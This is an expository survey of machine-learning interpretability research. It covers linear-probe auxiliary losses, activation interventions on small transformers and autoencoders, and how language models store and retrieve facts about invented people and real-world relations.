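In the game Flappy Bird, the player guides a bird through gaps between pipes by choosing at each moment whether to flap. Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, trained networks to predict what the bird would sense next. Their input came from 180 distances to the nearest obstacle, measured in different directions, rather than from the screen. A separate network compressed these distances to eight numbers. From those numbers and the bird's action, a recurrent network predicted the next eight numbers and whether the game would end.

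The game engine also knows the bird's true height, vertical velocity and rotation. Zahorodnii used these three values as labels in an auxiliary loss:

L_total = L_pred + λ·MSE(linear probe)

L_pred is the loss for the prediction task. The second term is the squared error of a linear probe trained jointly with the recurrent network to read the three values from the network's hidden state.

With λ = 0, the network learns only to predict. The prediction loss kept falling as λ rose to 64, on both training and test games, even though the network then had a second task to learn. A network trained with λ = 64 predicted about as well as one twice its size trained with λ = 0.

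Training was also more stable at λ = 64, where 62.5% of networks with 256 hidden units reached the 500th epoch without diverging, compared with 10% at λ = 0. Some of the improvement in prediction may therefore come from more stable training rather than a better internal representation of the game.

The three labelled features became easier to decode, as expected, since the loss rewarded that. The features describing the pipes were not in the loss, so their result is more informative. Linear probes decoded them better at λ = 64 than from an untrained network, but no better at λ = 0. Learning to predict the next observation was not enough to make the pipes linearly decodable, although learning to predict the next move had been enough for the Othello board.

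Zahorodnii suggests that the probe loss led to a more complete model of the game. This is consistent with the finding that training on a single question makes other variables harder to decode, because these networks still had to predict everything the bird would sense. But there may be a simpler explanation. The games came from an expert player, who flies towards the gaps, so the bird's height partly reveals the height of the next gap. A probe could rely on this correlation without any separate representation of the pipes. Testing the probes on games in which the bird flies at random heights would help rule this out.

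### Separating the labels from the linear form

The probe loss gives the network information about which quantities to track, and it also requires the network to encode them linearly. The information is useful in itself, because the bird's velocity can't be determined from a single set of distances. Comparing λ = 0 with λ = 64 can't show whether the predictions improved because of this information or because of the linear encoding.

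Zahorodnii does not report two controls that could help explain why predictions improved. The first would use the same labels but replace the linear probe with a small non-linear network. If predictions improved just as much, the benefit would come from the information in the labels, but if they improved less, the linear form would matter too. The second would keep the linear probe but shuffle the labels between games, to test whether any extra loss stabilises training.

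The same distinction applies when researchers measure decodability after training. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) fits both linear and non-linear probes to models of simple physical systems such as a pendulum. If a non-linear probe decoded height in the Flappy Bird networks equally well at both values of λ, but a linear probe decoded it well only at λ = 64, the auxiliary loss would have changed how the networks represented height without adding information about it. If both probes did better at λ = 64, the loss would have added information.

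Zahorodnii didn't change the hidden state along the probe's directions, so there is no direct evidence that the predictions depend on those directions. Zahorodnii also ran the networks on their own predictions instead of input from the game. With λ = 64, errors grew more slowly while the bird flew between pipes, but not while it passed through a gap.

### The running sum in long multiplication

In Flappy Bird, labels for a hidden layer somewhat improved a network that already worked. In a 2025 experiment, researchers trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers and output the product directly, starting with the ones digit. The transformers failed without hidden-layer labels but reached near-perfect accuracy with them.

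Long multiplication adds up the products of digit pairs in each column, together with the carry from the column to its right. The result is the column's running sum:

running sum = products in the column + carry

The last digit of the running sum goes into the answer, and the rest becomes the next carry. For 8331 × 5015, the columns from right to left are:

| Column | Products | Carry | Running sum | Digit of the answer |
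|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1×1 + 3×5 = 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| 3 | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 = 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| 4 | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 = 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| 5 | 3×5 + 3×0 + 8×1 = 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| 6 | 3×5 + 8×0 = 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| 7 | 8×5 = 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 8 | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The answer is 41,779,965. Its middle digits are the hardest because they depend on the most digit pairs and on carries from several columns. The running sum is useful because it condenses all of this into one number.

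A two-layer transformer trained only on questions and answers got about 1% of the products and about 81% of the individual digits right, but it learned only the first two columns and the last one well. A 12-layer transformer did no better, so the problem was not simply a lack of capacity.

The same two-layer architecture reached 100% with implicit chain-of-thought training. In this method, the examples at first include written working between the question and the answer. The researchers removed eight more tokens of working in each epoch, until the model had to answer immediately.

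Linear probes recovered the running sum from the model trained with written working, but recovered it poorly from the model trained only on answers. The successful model had learned to encode a useful quantity that was never written out in its training data. The written working showed one number multiplied by each digit of the other, with the resulting rows added up, as people do on paper, while a running sum combines products from several of those rows.

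### Training a linear head on the running sum

This suggested a way to train the model without any written working. The researchers attached a linear head to each of two attention heads in the second layer. At each of the eight answer positions, the linear heads had to predict that column's running sum:

total loss = loss on the answer + λ × average of (prediction − running sum)²

With this addition, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy.

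The auxiliary loss creates a linear structure that arranges the running sums by size, with 19 next to 20. A correct answer guarantees a different linear structure, because the output layer has to separate the ten possible digits. That structure groups 19 with 49, since both end in 9. The heads read the running sum before the last MLP, which can then convert it into a digit.

Two observations suggest the model uses the running sum. The auxiliary loss doesn't reward correct digits, yet the digits became correct. The model also learned to attend to the digit pairs each column needs, in a pattern similar to that of the model trained with disappearing steps. This evidence is strong but indirect, because the auxiliary loss might help mainly by teaching the model where to attend. A direct test would change the running sum inside the model and check whether the digit changes to match.

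### Changing the carry inside a model

In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) ran a test of this kind on transformers that had learned four-digit multiplication without intermediate labels. They found that putting a space between neighbouring digits raised accuracy from 1% to 89% in the best of three runs. They suggest the space helps because the model predicts the next digit from that position and has nothing else to represent there.

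To test whether the model uses the carry, Satariyan and colleagues paired multiplications with different carries into one column. The products in that column nearly always had the same total. For example, products totaling 48 and a carry of 10 give a running sum of 58 and the digit 8, while the same products and a carry of 5 give 53 and the digit 3. If the model uses the carry, copying the hidden state from the second multiplication into the first should change the 8 to a 3.

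For a middle column, replacing the hidden state at one position after the fifth of six layers produced the expected digit in 84% of cases, so the later computation uses the information at that position. That information could be either the carry or the running sum, since the two differ only by the total that the researchers held fixed. For some other columns, replacing the state at one position had a much weaker effect.

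These models show that labels for the running sum aren't necessary. They also encoded the carry differently, as an angle around a ring. A linear probe is poorly suited to a ring, because two different carries on opposite sides can have the same score along any one direction. Training with a linear head instead rewards arranging the carries along a line. However, the models also differed in size and input format, so the linear head may not explain the difference.

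A probe score alone would be a poor substitute for this kind of test, as Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found with another arithmetic task. They trained transformers to report one digit of a number N written in base B, where D gives the digit's position:

digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient 255/16 rounds down to 15, which is also the answer. At D's position in the input, linear probes predicted the quotient with an r² of 0.96, while a regression on N, B and D reached only 0.50. This is consistent with the model computing the quotient there and passing it on to the answer.

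Darade and Thorat tested this by replacing what the answer positions read from that position with what they would have read there in another problem. When the second problem had a different N or B, the answer never changed, although the quotient depends on both. When it had a different D, the answer changed to match in 99.84% of cases, so the answer positions were reading D, not the quotient. The quotient was also fairly decodable before training, so some of the probe's success came from the untrained network.

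Results from small transformers may not apply to large language models. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) decoded arithmetic carries from language models, but in one experiment, swapping them between matched problems produced the full expected answer in none of the 64 test pairs. The swap may have targeted the wrong part of the hidden state, so the models may still use the carry.

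### Tying red to a direction chosen in advance

With a linear head, the designer chooses the layer and the property, but training determines the direction. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) chose the direction as well. They trained a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on colours given as amounts of red, green and blue. Its hidden state was four numbers, rescaled to length 1, and it reconstructed each colour from those alone.

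Fraser and Wielopolski assigned the direction v = (1, 0, 0, 0) to red. Whenever a training example had the label "red", they added a loss that pulls its hidden state z towards v:

anchor loss = 1 − z·v

A state of (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) has an anchor loss of 0.4, and (1, 0, 0, 0) has a loss of 0. Another term pushes the hidden states of different colours apart so they don't all end up in one region. In the main steering experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski used a second label, "vibrant", to pull bright, saturated colours towards the first two dimensions.

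### How few labels it took

On average, a network received 83 "red" labels over 96,064 training examples, or about 0.09%. The supervision was less sparse than this figure suggests, because the examples were repeated draws from only 512 colours, so each colour appeared about 188 times. Pure red had an 8% chance of receiving a label at each appearance, and the chance fell rapidly for colours less similar to it. These probabilities imply that about 30 colours, or 6% of the total, received at least one label.

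Even so, most reddish colours were labelled only a few of the times they appeared. The method probably works with so few labels because similar colours already have similar hidden states, so pulling some of them towards v also moves their neighbours. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, an earlier post from the same project, reports that the other hues formed a colour wheel although only red had a fixed point. It cautions that colours may suit the method unusually well because they already have a simple geometric structure.

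### Steering and removal

To suppress red temporarily, Fraser and Wielopolski subtracted the component along v from the hidden state. To remove it permanently, they set to zero all the weights leading into and out of the first dimension. They also trained a second kind of network with a five-dimensional hidden state, in which extra loss terms pushed all colours away from the first dimension so that only red would use it. The table shows how much each intervention increased the reconstruction error:

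| Colour | Suppression | Removal | Removal with a reserved dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

After suppression, the network reconstructed red as dark grey. For comparison, reconstructing pure red as medium grey gives an error of 0.25, and reconstructing it as a random colour gives an average error of about 0.33.

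Removing the first dimension damaged cyan as much as red, because the network had placed cyan, the opposite of red, at the negative end of the same dimension. Suppression spared cyan because the full version of the rule acts only on states with a positive component along v. The "red" labels had determined where red would go but hadn't prevented another colour from using the same dimension. This resembles leakage in a concept bottleneck model. Reserving the dimension fixed the problem but required loss terms that applied to every example, including the unlabelled ones.

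For each experiment in the table, Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks, shortlisted those with the best trade-offs, and reported the one whose intervention was most selective. They measured selectivity by how well a colour's similarity to red predicted its error after the intervention (r²). For suppression, the average r² was 0.95 (standard deviation 0.02), so the reported network was fairly typical. For removal with a reserved dimension, the average was 0.86 (standard deviation 0.15), so the intervention would have been less selective in a typical network.

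The training also needed guidance beyond the labels. Fraser and Wielopolski could not find fixed weights for the loss terms that worked. They adjusted the weights during training, partly by watching how the hidden states moved.

The method can also control a property that needs more than one direction. In another experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski confined vibrant colours to two of the four dimensions. Removing both damaged the colours of every hue they tested but left black, grey and white intact.

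These interventions give more direct evidence than the Flappy Bird or multiplication experiments that a model uses the chosen direction, because changing that direction changed the output as intended. The architecture made this easier, since all information had to pass through four or five numbers. In a transformer, information can bypass an anchored layer because each layer only adds to the hidden state. Fraser and Wielopolski recognise this as an open problem. They did not try the same edits on an ordinary autoencoder using a direction found by a probe after training, so it is unclear how much the anchoring improved control.

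### When the probe is part of the training

A linear probe is normally an outside check on a network. If the training loss includes the probe's error, high probe accuracy mainly shows that training reduced that error. For example, training could make a spare unit equal to the running sum while the next layer gives that unit a weight of zero. The probe would read the sum perfectly, but the network's answers would be the same as without the unit.

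Fitting a new probe after training doesn't solve this problem, even if researchers test it on new inputs, because the new probe can read the same spare unit.

*PhyLatent* (2026) takes this into account when evaluating a model that predicts how physical scenes change. On one task, a newly fitted linear probe explained 87.4% of the variation in the scene's physical state, compared with 74.4% for an earlier model. Because the new model was trained on related physical quantities, the paper treats the result as a measure of decodability, not as independent validation. It also notes that a more decodable state does not necessarily make a model better for planning.

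Probe accuracy can also become a worse guide to performance once a model is trained to improve it. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) used a linear probe to find the object that a robot's instructions referred to. The robot-control models, which were trained without the probe, tended to succeed more often on instructions for which the probe was more accurate. Adding linear heads to the training loss could raise probe accuracy without making the robot succeed more often, so researchers have to measure success separately.

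Independent evidence has to come from something the probe loss didn't directly reward. The pipe features in Flappy Bird qualify, but they are a weak test because they correlate with the bird's height. The correct digits in multiplication are stronger evidence because the loss on the running sum did not reward them. Interventions most directly test whether the model uses a representation, provided that researchers also check for damage to properties they did not mean to change. Removing red, for example, also damaged cyan.

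## Invented biographies: where a fact is stored and whether it can be named

In the experiments so far, the input contained everything needed to work out the property. The X-ray showed the bone spur, and the list of moves determined the Othello board. But a question such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" doesn't contain its answer, so a language model can answer it only if it stored the fact in its weights during training and can retrieve it from the name.

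With a model trained on web text, it is hard to tell whether a correct answer came from a biography or from a copy of the question in the training data. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people and training models from scratch on text about them.

### One biography and six questions

Each person has a unique name and six attributes. Allen-Zhu and Li chose five of the attributes independently at random, while the sixth, the city where the person works, depends on the employer. A program then wrote one sentence per attribute, using about 50 templates for each. The left column of this table, read downwards, is a complete biography:

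| Biography | Question |
|---|---|
| Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996. | What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger? |
| She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ. | What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger? |
| She received mentorship and guidance from faculty members at Massachusetts Institute of Technology. | Which university did Anya Briar Forger study? |
| She completed her education with a focus on Communications. | What major did Anya Briar Forger study? |
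| She had a professional role at Meta Platforms. | Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for? |
| She was employed in Menlo Park, CA. | Where did Anya Briar Forger work? |

The main model had 124 million parameters and at first learned only to predict the next token of the biographies. It reached over 99% accuracy on the tokens that state the attributes. The researchers then fine-tuned it to answer the six questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. Because the attributes were random, the model couldn't work out the second half's answers from the first half's and had to retrieve them from what it had learned from the biographies.

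### Near-perfect answers that did not carry over

When each person had a single biography with the sentences in a fixed order, this naming training failed on the other half of the people. Fine-tuning all the weights gave near-perfect answers about the people in the training questions but almost no correct answers about anyone else. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, did slightly better, with 9.7% of answers correct. More than half of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the person's name in the biography. A model with over five times as many parameters, trained for 1,350 passes over the biographies instead of 540, also failed.

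Allen-Zhu and Li then gave each person five biographies, each with different wording and sentence order. After the same question training, the model correctly answered 96.6% of the questions about the other half.

### Probing along the biography and from the name alone

To find out why, they probed the models after training on the biographies but before any questions. In position-based probing, the model reads a biography, and a linear classifier tries to predict each attribute from the last layer's hidden state at six positions, each just before the biography states an attribute. If the classifier can predict the employer at the first position, the model has linked the employer to the name. In query-based probing, the model reads only the person's full name between a start token and an end token, and the classifier uses the hidden state at the end token.

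Both methods are only nearly linear, because Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a small change to the embedding layer. This layer is a table that converts each token into the first hidden state:

new table = old table + A × B

For position-based probing, A has two columns and B has two rows, so the change can move each token's numbers only along two shared directions. The change has about 102,000 adjustable numbers, while the table has 38.6 million. Query-based probing uses 16 directions because its input is a name on its own, which is unlike the text the model was trained on.

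The rest of the network stays frozen, but the altered numbers pass through all twelve of its layers, so the hidden states change too. A probe with this freedom could in principle compute part of the answer itself. That is unlikely to explain the results, because employers were chosen at random and can't be inferred from names. To predict the employers of people it was not fitted to, the probe has to use what the network stored. The same kind of probe also failed on the models trained on single biographies.

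The table compares position-based probing for the employer with the accuracy of answers about the other half, averaged over all six attributes. Always guessing the most common employer would be right about 1.5% of the time.

| Biographies per person | Employer decodable at first position | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed order | about 2% | 9.7% |
| One, random order | 21.4% | 4.4% |
| Five, different wording, same order | 5.5% | 41% |
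| Five, same wording, different orders | 97.0% | 70% |
| Five, different wording and orders | 99.9% | 96.6% |

The 21.4% is less impressive than it looks because about 17 points would come from biographies that state the employer first. These make up a sixth of the randomly ordered biographies, and in them the probe reads the hidden state just before the employer appears.

With one fixed biography per person, accuracy for the employer stayed at about 2% through the birth date, birth city, university and major, then jumped to nearly 100% just before the biography stated it. The model had memorised the employer but had linked it to all the preceding text, which is enough to predict the next token. With 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, the two together identify more than 99% of the people. The model can therefore learn that someone with this birth date and birth city works at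 Meta without linking Meta to the name. A question that gives only the name lacks the details the model relies on.

Reordering the sentences makes this shortcut unreliable, because the employer sometimes comes before the other attributes and only the name always precedes it. Repeating the full name in every sentence also made the employer decodable with more than 50% accuracy well before the biography stated it, even with one fixed biography.

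Linear probes can miss information, but Allen-Zhu and Li found that the position-based probe did not improve significantly when they allowed small changes inside the frozen network. Training the models on questions is a much more flexible test than a linear probe, and it failed on the same models. Across the different kinds of biography, query-based probe accuracy closely tracked the accuracy of answers about the other half. This is a correlation, since the researchers didn't edit the hidden state at the name and check whether the answer changed.

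In these results, training a model to name some people's employers didn't always make other people's employers retrievable. Each correct answer requires a linear separation at the answer position, and the fine-tuned model achieved this for tens of thousands of people, but it could do so by memorising each answer separately. When the model had first been trained on varied biographies, the facts were already decodable from the names, and the same fine-tuning taught it to retrieve them for everyone.

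### Questions from the start

Training on the questions and biographies together can make up for a lack of variety in the biographies. In what Allen-Zhu and Li call mixed training, a new model learned from everyone's biographies and from questions about half of the people at the same time. With one fixed biography per person, it correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, compared with 9.7% when the questions came after the biographies.

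Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to "studying to pass the test", based on the order in which the model's skills improved. The model first learned the answers to the training questions, which then helped it memorise the same people's biographies. Its memory of the other people's biographies caught up later, and its answers about them improved last. A student might learn from past exam questions in the same way, then use the textbook to answer other questions.

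A plausible explanation is that a question contains only a name and the attribute it asks for, so the model ties the first facts it learns to names and may store later facts the same way. Consistent with this, a larger share of questions in the training data improved the answers about the other half. However, the share in the main experiment was extreme, as questions and answers made up 80% of the training text.

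Allen-Zhu and Li report no probes of the mixed-trained models, so their results don't show whether mixed training makes the facts decodable from the name. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) provide related evidence in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*. They fine-tuned three pretrained models, with 2.8 to 4 billion parameters, on 10,000 invented people with one biography each. Models trained on the biographies and questions together were over 38 points more accurate on people without training questions than models trained on the biographies first and the questions afterwards.

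The researchers fitted a linear probe to hidden states from questions, at a late layer of the language model Llama-3.2-3B. They then applied it to questions and biographies about people whose questions the model had not seen. When the model had trained on the biographies first and the questions afterwards, the probe could decode many facts from the biographies but few of them from the questions. After mixed training, it could decode most of them from both. For a person's job, the hidden states from the biography and the question were similar enough for successful recall in 76% of cases after mixed training, compared with 20% when the questions came afterwards. The probe accuracies are better evidence than this similarity, because the researchers measured the similarity along directions they had chosen partly to separate successful from failed recall.

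But in a further test on biography text, linear classifiers did much better when the model had read both the name and the words that introduce the attribute, such as "was involved in work as". After mixed training, the name plus these words gave 81.6% of the accuracy that the full preceding text gave for a person's job, compared with 47.8% when the questions came later. Mixed training seems to have made decoding the job depend less on the other details, without making the job fully decodable at the name. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier probe results, because those probes read models trained from scratch and included the trainable change to the embedding layer.

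### When later naming training does carry over

Question training after memorisation sometimes works. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) taught 100 invented facts for each of five relations, such as "mother", to the pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each fact was written as two names with a meaningless token between them. They then fine-tuned the model for one pass on 50 of the facts for each relation, using an ordinary prompt such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" It reached 76% accuracy on facts left out of this fine-tuning. Seven other pretrained models also improved.

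The wording of these facts didn't vary, but the model also had no birth date or university to rely on. Its only clues to the second name were the first name and the token. The result is therefore compatible with Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation, but it contradicts the broader claim that a fact memorised in one form can't be retrieved after fine-tuning.

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, give a theory of when training on some questions unlocks other facts. In their simplified model, the error on facts without training questions is at most

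R × exp(−nK² / 2R²)

Here R is the number of interchangeable phrasings, K is the number of phrasings in which the model saw each fact, and n is the number of training questions. Doubling K quadruples the exponent, which is consistent with the benefit of varied wording.

But the formula doesn't explain the failure with single biographies. With about 50 phrasings, 50,000 questions per attribute and K = 1, it bounds the error rate at 50 × exp(−10), or about 0.2%, yet the actual model got most answers wrong. That model doesn't meet all the theorem's conditions. The theory also leaves out the shortcut of relying on earlier attributes, because each of its sentences has only one name and one fact.

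A model can also fail to name a fact because of how the request is phrased. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of the small language model Pythia-410M on invented countries and capitals. The first copy saw only statements like "The capital of A is B", while the second also saw the same facts as questions, commands and other forms. Both copies were then trained on the same new countries, using only statements. Given the prompt "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen in training, the first copy almost never produced the right capital, while the second did 97.7% of the time.

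The earlier practice helped even when it was about currencies or paired countries with the wrong capitals. The second copy had therefore learned how to respond to a kind of request before it learned the facts.

Jang and colleagues also took the copy trained only on statements and replaced the hidden state at the answer position of the failing prompt with one from a statement prompt. Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. Adding a single fixed direction to that hidden state raised it to 92.1%, while replacing the hidden state at the country's name had no effect. The copy had stored the capitals in a retrievable form, and the problem was at the answer position. Wrong answers alone therefore don't show that a model has failed to link a fact to a name. For the single biographies, the evidence of that failure comes from the probes.

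A model that can name a fact may not be able to use it in other ways. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught pretrained models unfamiliar biomedical and academic facts. The models recalled at least 97% of the facts when asked directly, but correctly answered only 5 to 18% of questions that required chaining two facts.

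Dai and colleagues then copied the hidden state at an entity's name from one layer to another within the same model. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, this raised accuracy on chained biomedical questions from 12.4% to 50.4%. The needed information was evidently present, but at a layer where the model didn't use it for the second step. The 50.4% is an upper limit, because they report the most effective choice of layers.

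### How closely the biographies resemble web text

One fixed biography per person is a harsh test, because real texts about the same person vary in wording and order and often repeat the name. To make the biographies more realistic, Allen-Zhu and Li had a Llama model write another set, adding details such as hobbies and promotions. Training on one such biography per person, mixed with questions, gave 77.7% accuracy on people who had no questions in the training data. When the questions came after the biographies instead, accuracy was only about 10%, so more natural prose did not solve the problem.

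Web text also covers some people far more than others. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this by adding 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, then training the model on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on people with a single randomly ordered biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. These people's attributes also became decodable earlier in the biography. Variety in some people's biographies can therefore affect how a model stores facts about others. But adding text from Wikipedia and books instead of the celebrity biographies did not help, so variety in unrelated text may not be enough.

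Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, confirmed that variety matters, using their own version of the biographies. Random sentence order was crucial, and some variety in wording was also necessary. Models learned facts about individuals only after a long plateau, during which attention from the attribute back to the name grew stronger. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared. Making some people appear more often than others, as on the web, shortened the plateau, but too much imbalance led to overfitting.

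These data sets still consist of short texts that list a few unrelated facts. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) created longer documents about fictional events, in the style of web pages, for *FictionalQA*, and describe how hard it is to make such data realistic.

Results on real documents support the advice to vary the text. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) reports that training on varied study material generated from Wikipedia pages gave 66% accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 16% for training on the pages themselves. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, Allen-Zhu (2025) cites a comparison by Nvidia in which models trained on a partly rewritten web corpus scored on average 3 points higher than models trained on one corpus without rewriting and 7 points higher than models trained on another. The partly rewritten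 corpus also used different quality filters, so rewriting may not explain the whole gain. Neither comparison included probes, so they don't show whether the rewritten text made facts easier to decode from names.

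## Real-world facts: linear structure that precedes new names

In the biography experiments, training a model to name some people's employers carried over to other people only when the employers were already decodable from the names. Linear structure may therefore have to come before successful naming. Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested this in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, using facts that language models had learned from ordinary text.

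### Continents renamed after animals

A pretrained language model can usually place Paris in Europe and Tokyo in Asia. Mehri and Schütze randomly assigned an animal to each continent, such as a crab to Europe and a zebra to Asia. They then fine-tuned the model to name the animals for some places, without mentioning the continents or the rule. The training sentences described emblems in a fictional novel, so they did not teach the model false facts about the real world.

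The test used places left out of training. After training on "Paris: crab", a model should output "crab" for Munich if it uses the information it already has about continents. The answer can't have appeared in its training data, because the researchers assigned animals to continents at random.

They repeated this with 70 relations, including a company's headquarters and a town's official language, and 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each answer had to be shared by at least four subjects for training and one for testing. This ruled out relations such as a company's chief executive, where nearly every answer belongs to a single subject, leaving no other subject with the same answer to test on.

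### How they measured readability, recall and generalization

Each relation received three scores in each model:

- Readability before fine-tuning, which Mehri and Schütze call Pre-linearity, is how well a linear probe predicts the continent from the pretrained model's hidden state at "Paris".
- Recall is how often the pretrained model gives the right continent when it has to choose among the continents.
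- Generalization is how often the fine-tuned model gives the right animal for places left out of the training, using a sentence whose wording is also new.

All three scores give each continent equal weight, however many places it has.

For the probe, the researchers reduced each hidden state to its position along the 16 directions in which the subjects differ most. They fitted the probe to nine tenths of the fine-tuning subjects and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every subject had been tested. They chose the layer using only the fitting data, and subtracted the score for always guessing the most common answer from the probe's score.

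The prompt for continents was "Paris is located in". "Paris" comes first, so the probe tests whether the continent is decodable before the model is asked about it. This isn't true of every relation, because some prompts named the property first.

### Readability predicts success better than recall

Within each model, readability correlated with generalization at 0.87 to 0.92 across the 70 relations, while recall correlated with generalization at only 0.63 to 0.74. When Mehri and Schütze controlled for recall, the correlation for readability was still 0.79 to 0.86. When they controlled for readability instead, the correlation for recall fell to between 0.40 and 0.58. A model can therefore recall a set of facts but fail to learn new names based on them.

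The researchers also controlled for the number of possible answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects appeared in a large collection of pretraining text. With recall also controlled, the correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82. Squaring these figures shows that readability accounted for about half to two thirds of the variation in generalization that the controls left unexplained.

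The choice of animals made little difference. In the smallest model, 13 other kinds of label, such as artifacts and substances, gave correlations of 0.91 to 0.93.

Like the fine-tuned model, the probe has to learn a grouping from some places and extend it to others. Both learn from nearly the same places, so their scores may agree partly because some groupings are harder than others for any method to learn. A non-linear probe would help show whether the linear form itself matters, but Mehri and Schütze don't report one.

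### Wrong animals that match the probe's answers

The fine-tuned models gave 37,571 wrong answers. Mehri and Schütze translated each wrong label back into an answer to the original question, so "zebra" for Munich became "Asia". They then checked whether the probe or the pretrained model itself ranked Asia among its top three continents for Munich. When several explanations predicted the same wrong answer, they split the credit equally among them.

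A fine-tuned model might say "zebra" too often for every place, which would produce some matches by chance. The researchers therefore shuffled each model's wrong answers among its test subjects and repeated the analysis:

| Source of the three highest-ranked answers | Share of errors explained | Share after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 21.5% | 8.8% |
| Pretrained model | 11.5% | 7.3% |

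The probe exceeded its shuffled baseline by 12.7 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for the pretrained model's own answers. This result concerns individual places within a relation, so differences between easy and hard relations can't fully explain it. But the probe explained only about a fifth of the errors. Some matches were with its second or third choice when its first choice was correct, so the probe itself wouldn't have made all of those mistakes.

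### Perfect training answers for every relation

Every model learned all its training names perfectly, whether or not the original relation was linearly readable. Each model saw every training subject 80 times, 20 times in each of four wordings, which was evidently enough to memorise the labels one by one. Prior linear structure therefore mattered only for places the model had not been trained to name.

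If a relation had no readable structure in the pretrained model, fine-tuning must have created the separation in the final layer that correct answers require. Mehri and Schütze report probes of the pretrained models only, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning also made the relation more readable at the place names, or for places left out of training.

The evidence is also correlational, since the researchers compared relations that differed in readability but didn't change any relation's readability. The biography experiments come closer to a causal test, because rewording the biographies changed whether employers were decodable without changing the employers.

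### The linear relational embedding

The theories of next-token training explain why linear structure might form, but not why a model has it for some relations and lacks it for others. Much of the research on this question uses the linear relational embedding, or LRE. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, used it to approximate how a model gets from a subject to an answer:

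o ≈ Ws + b

For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", s is the hidden state at the end of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and o is the last hidden state at the answer position, where the model predicts "trumpet". W is a matrix and b is a list of constants. A linear probe chooses from a fixed set of answers, while an LRE predicts a hidden state that the output layer can convert into any token.

Hernandez and colleagues calculated W and b from the model's own computation. If F is the function that turns s into o, then near an example s₀

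F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀)

Here W contains the slopes, which are how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. If s and o were each a single number, with F(2) = 5 and a slope of 3 at that point, the approximation would be 5 + 3(s − 2), or 3s − 1, which gives 6.5 for s = 2.5. The researchers averaged W and b over eight examples of a relation, then multiplied W by a constant greater than one because the calculated slopes were too shallow.

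They evaluated the result in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the LRE and the full model predict the same first token. Causality measures whether the LRE can be run backwards to change the model's answer. To replace "trumpet" with "guitar", the researchers took the final state o′ of a guitarist and changed the hidden state at "Miles Davis" by approximately

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

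The edit succeeded if the model's top prediction became "guitar". A high causality score is therefore evidence that the relation is linearly represented, not just decodable.

Hernandez and colleagues found LREs that worked for most subjects in 48% of the 47 relations they tested. The language model GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method the researchers tried exceeded 6% faithfulness for that relation. GPT-J could therefore name these people even though they could not find linear structure for the relation at the companies' names.

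Linear structure can also be present when a model gives the wrong name. The researchers showed GPT-J a false statement, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", twice and asked it to complete the statement a third time. Across 11,891 such prompts, the model's top answer was correct 2% of the time, while applying the LRE to the hidden state at the subject gave the correct answer 54% of the time.

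LRE scores can understate or overstate linear structure. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* fits a linear probe directly to the model's answer probabilities and finds linear relations that LREs miss, so a low score doesn't rule out linear structure. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found that two relations about presidents had perfect faithfulness scores only because both the model and the LRE predicted the space before the year. After correction, the scores were 0.74 and 0.79. For the relation between people and their universities, the model's first token was "University" in 54 of 91 cases.

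### How often subject and object occur together

Ordinary pretraining already trains a model to name properties. For example, when a text continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", the model lowers its training loss by predicting the capital's name. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, investigated whether a relation becomes linear once the model has seen enough such examples.

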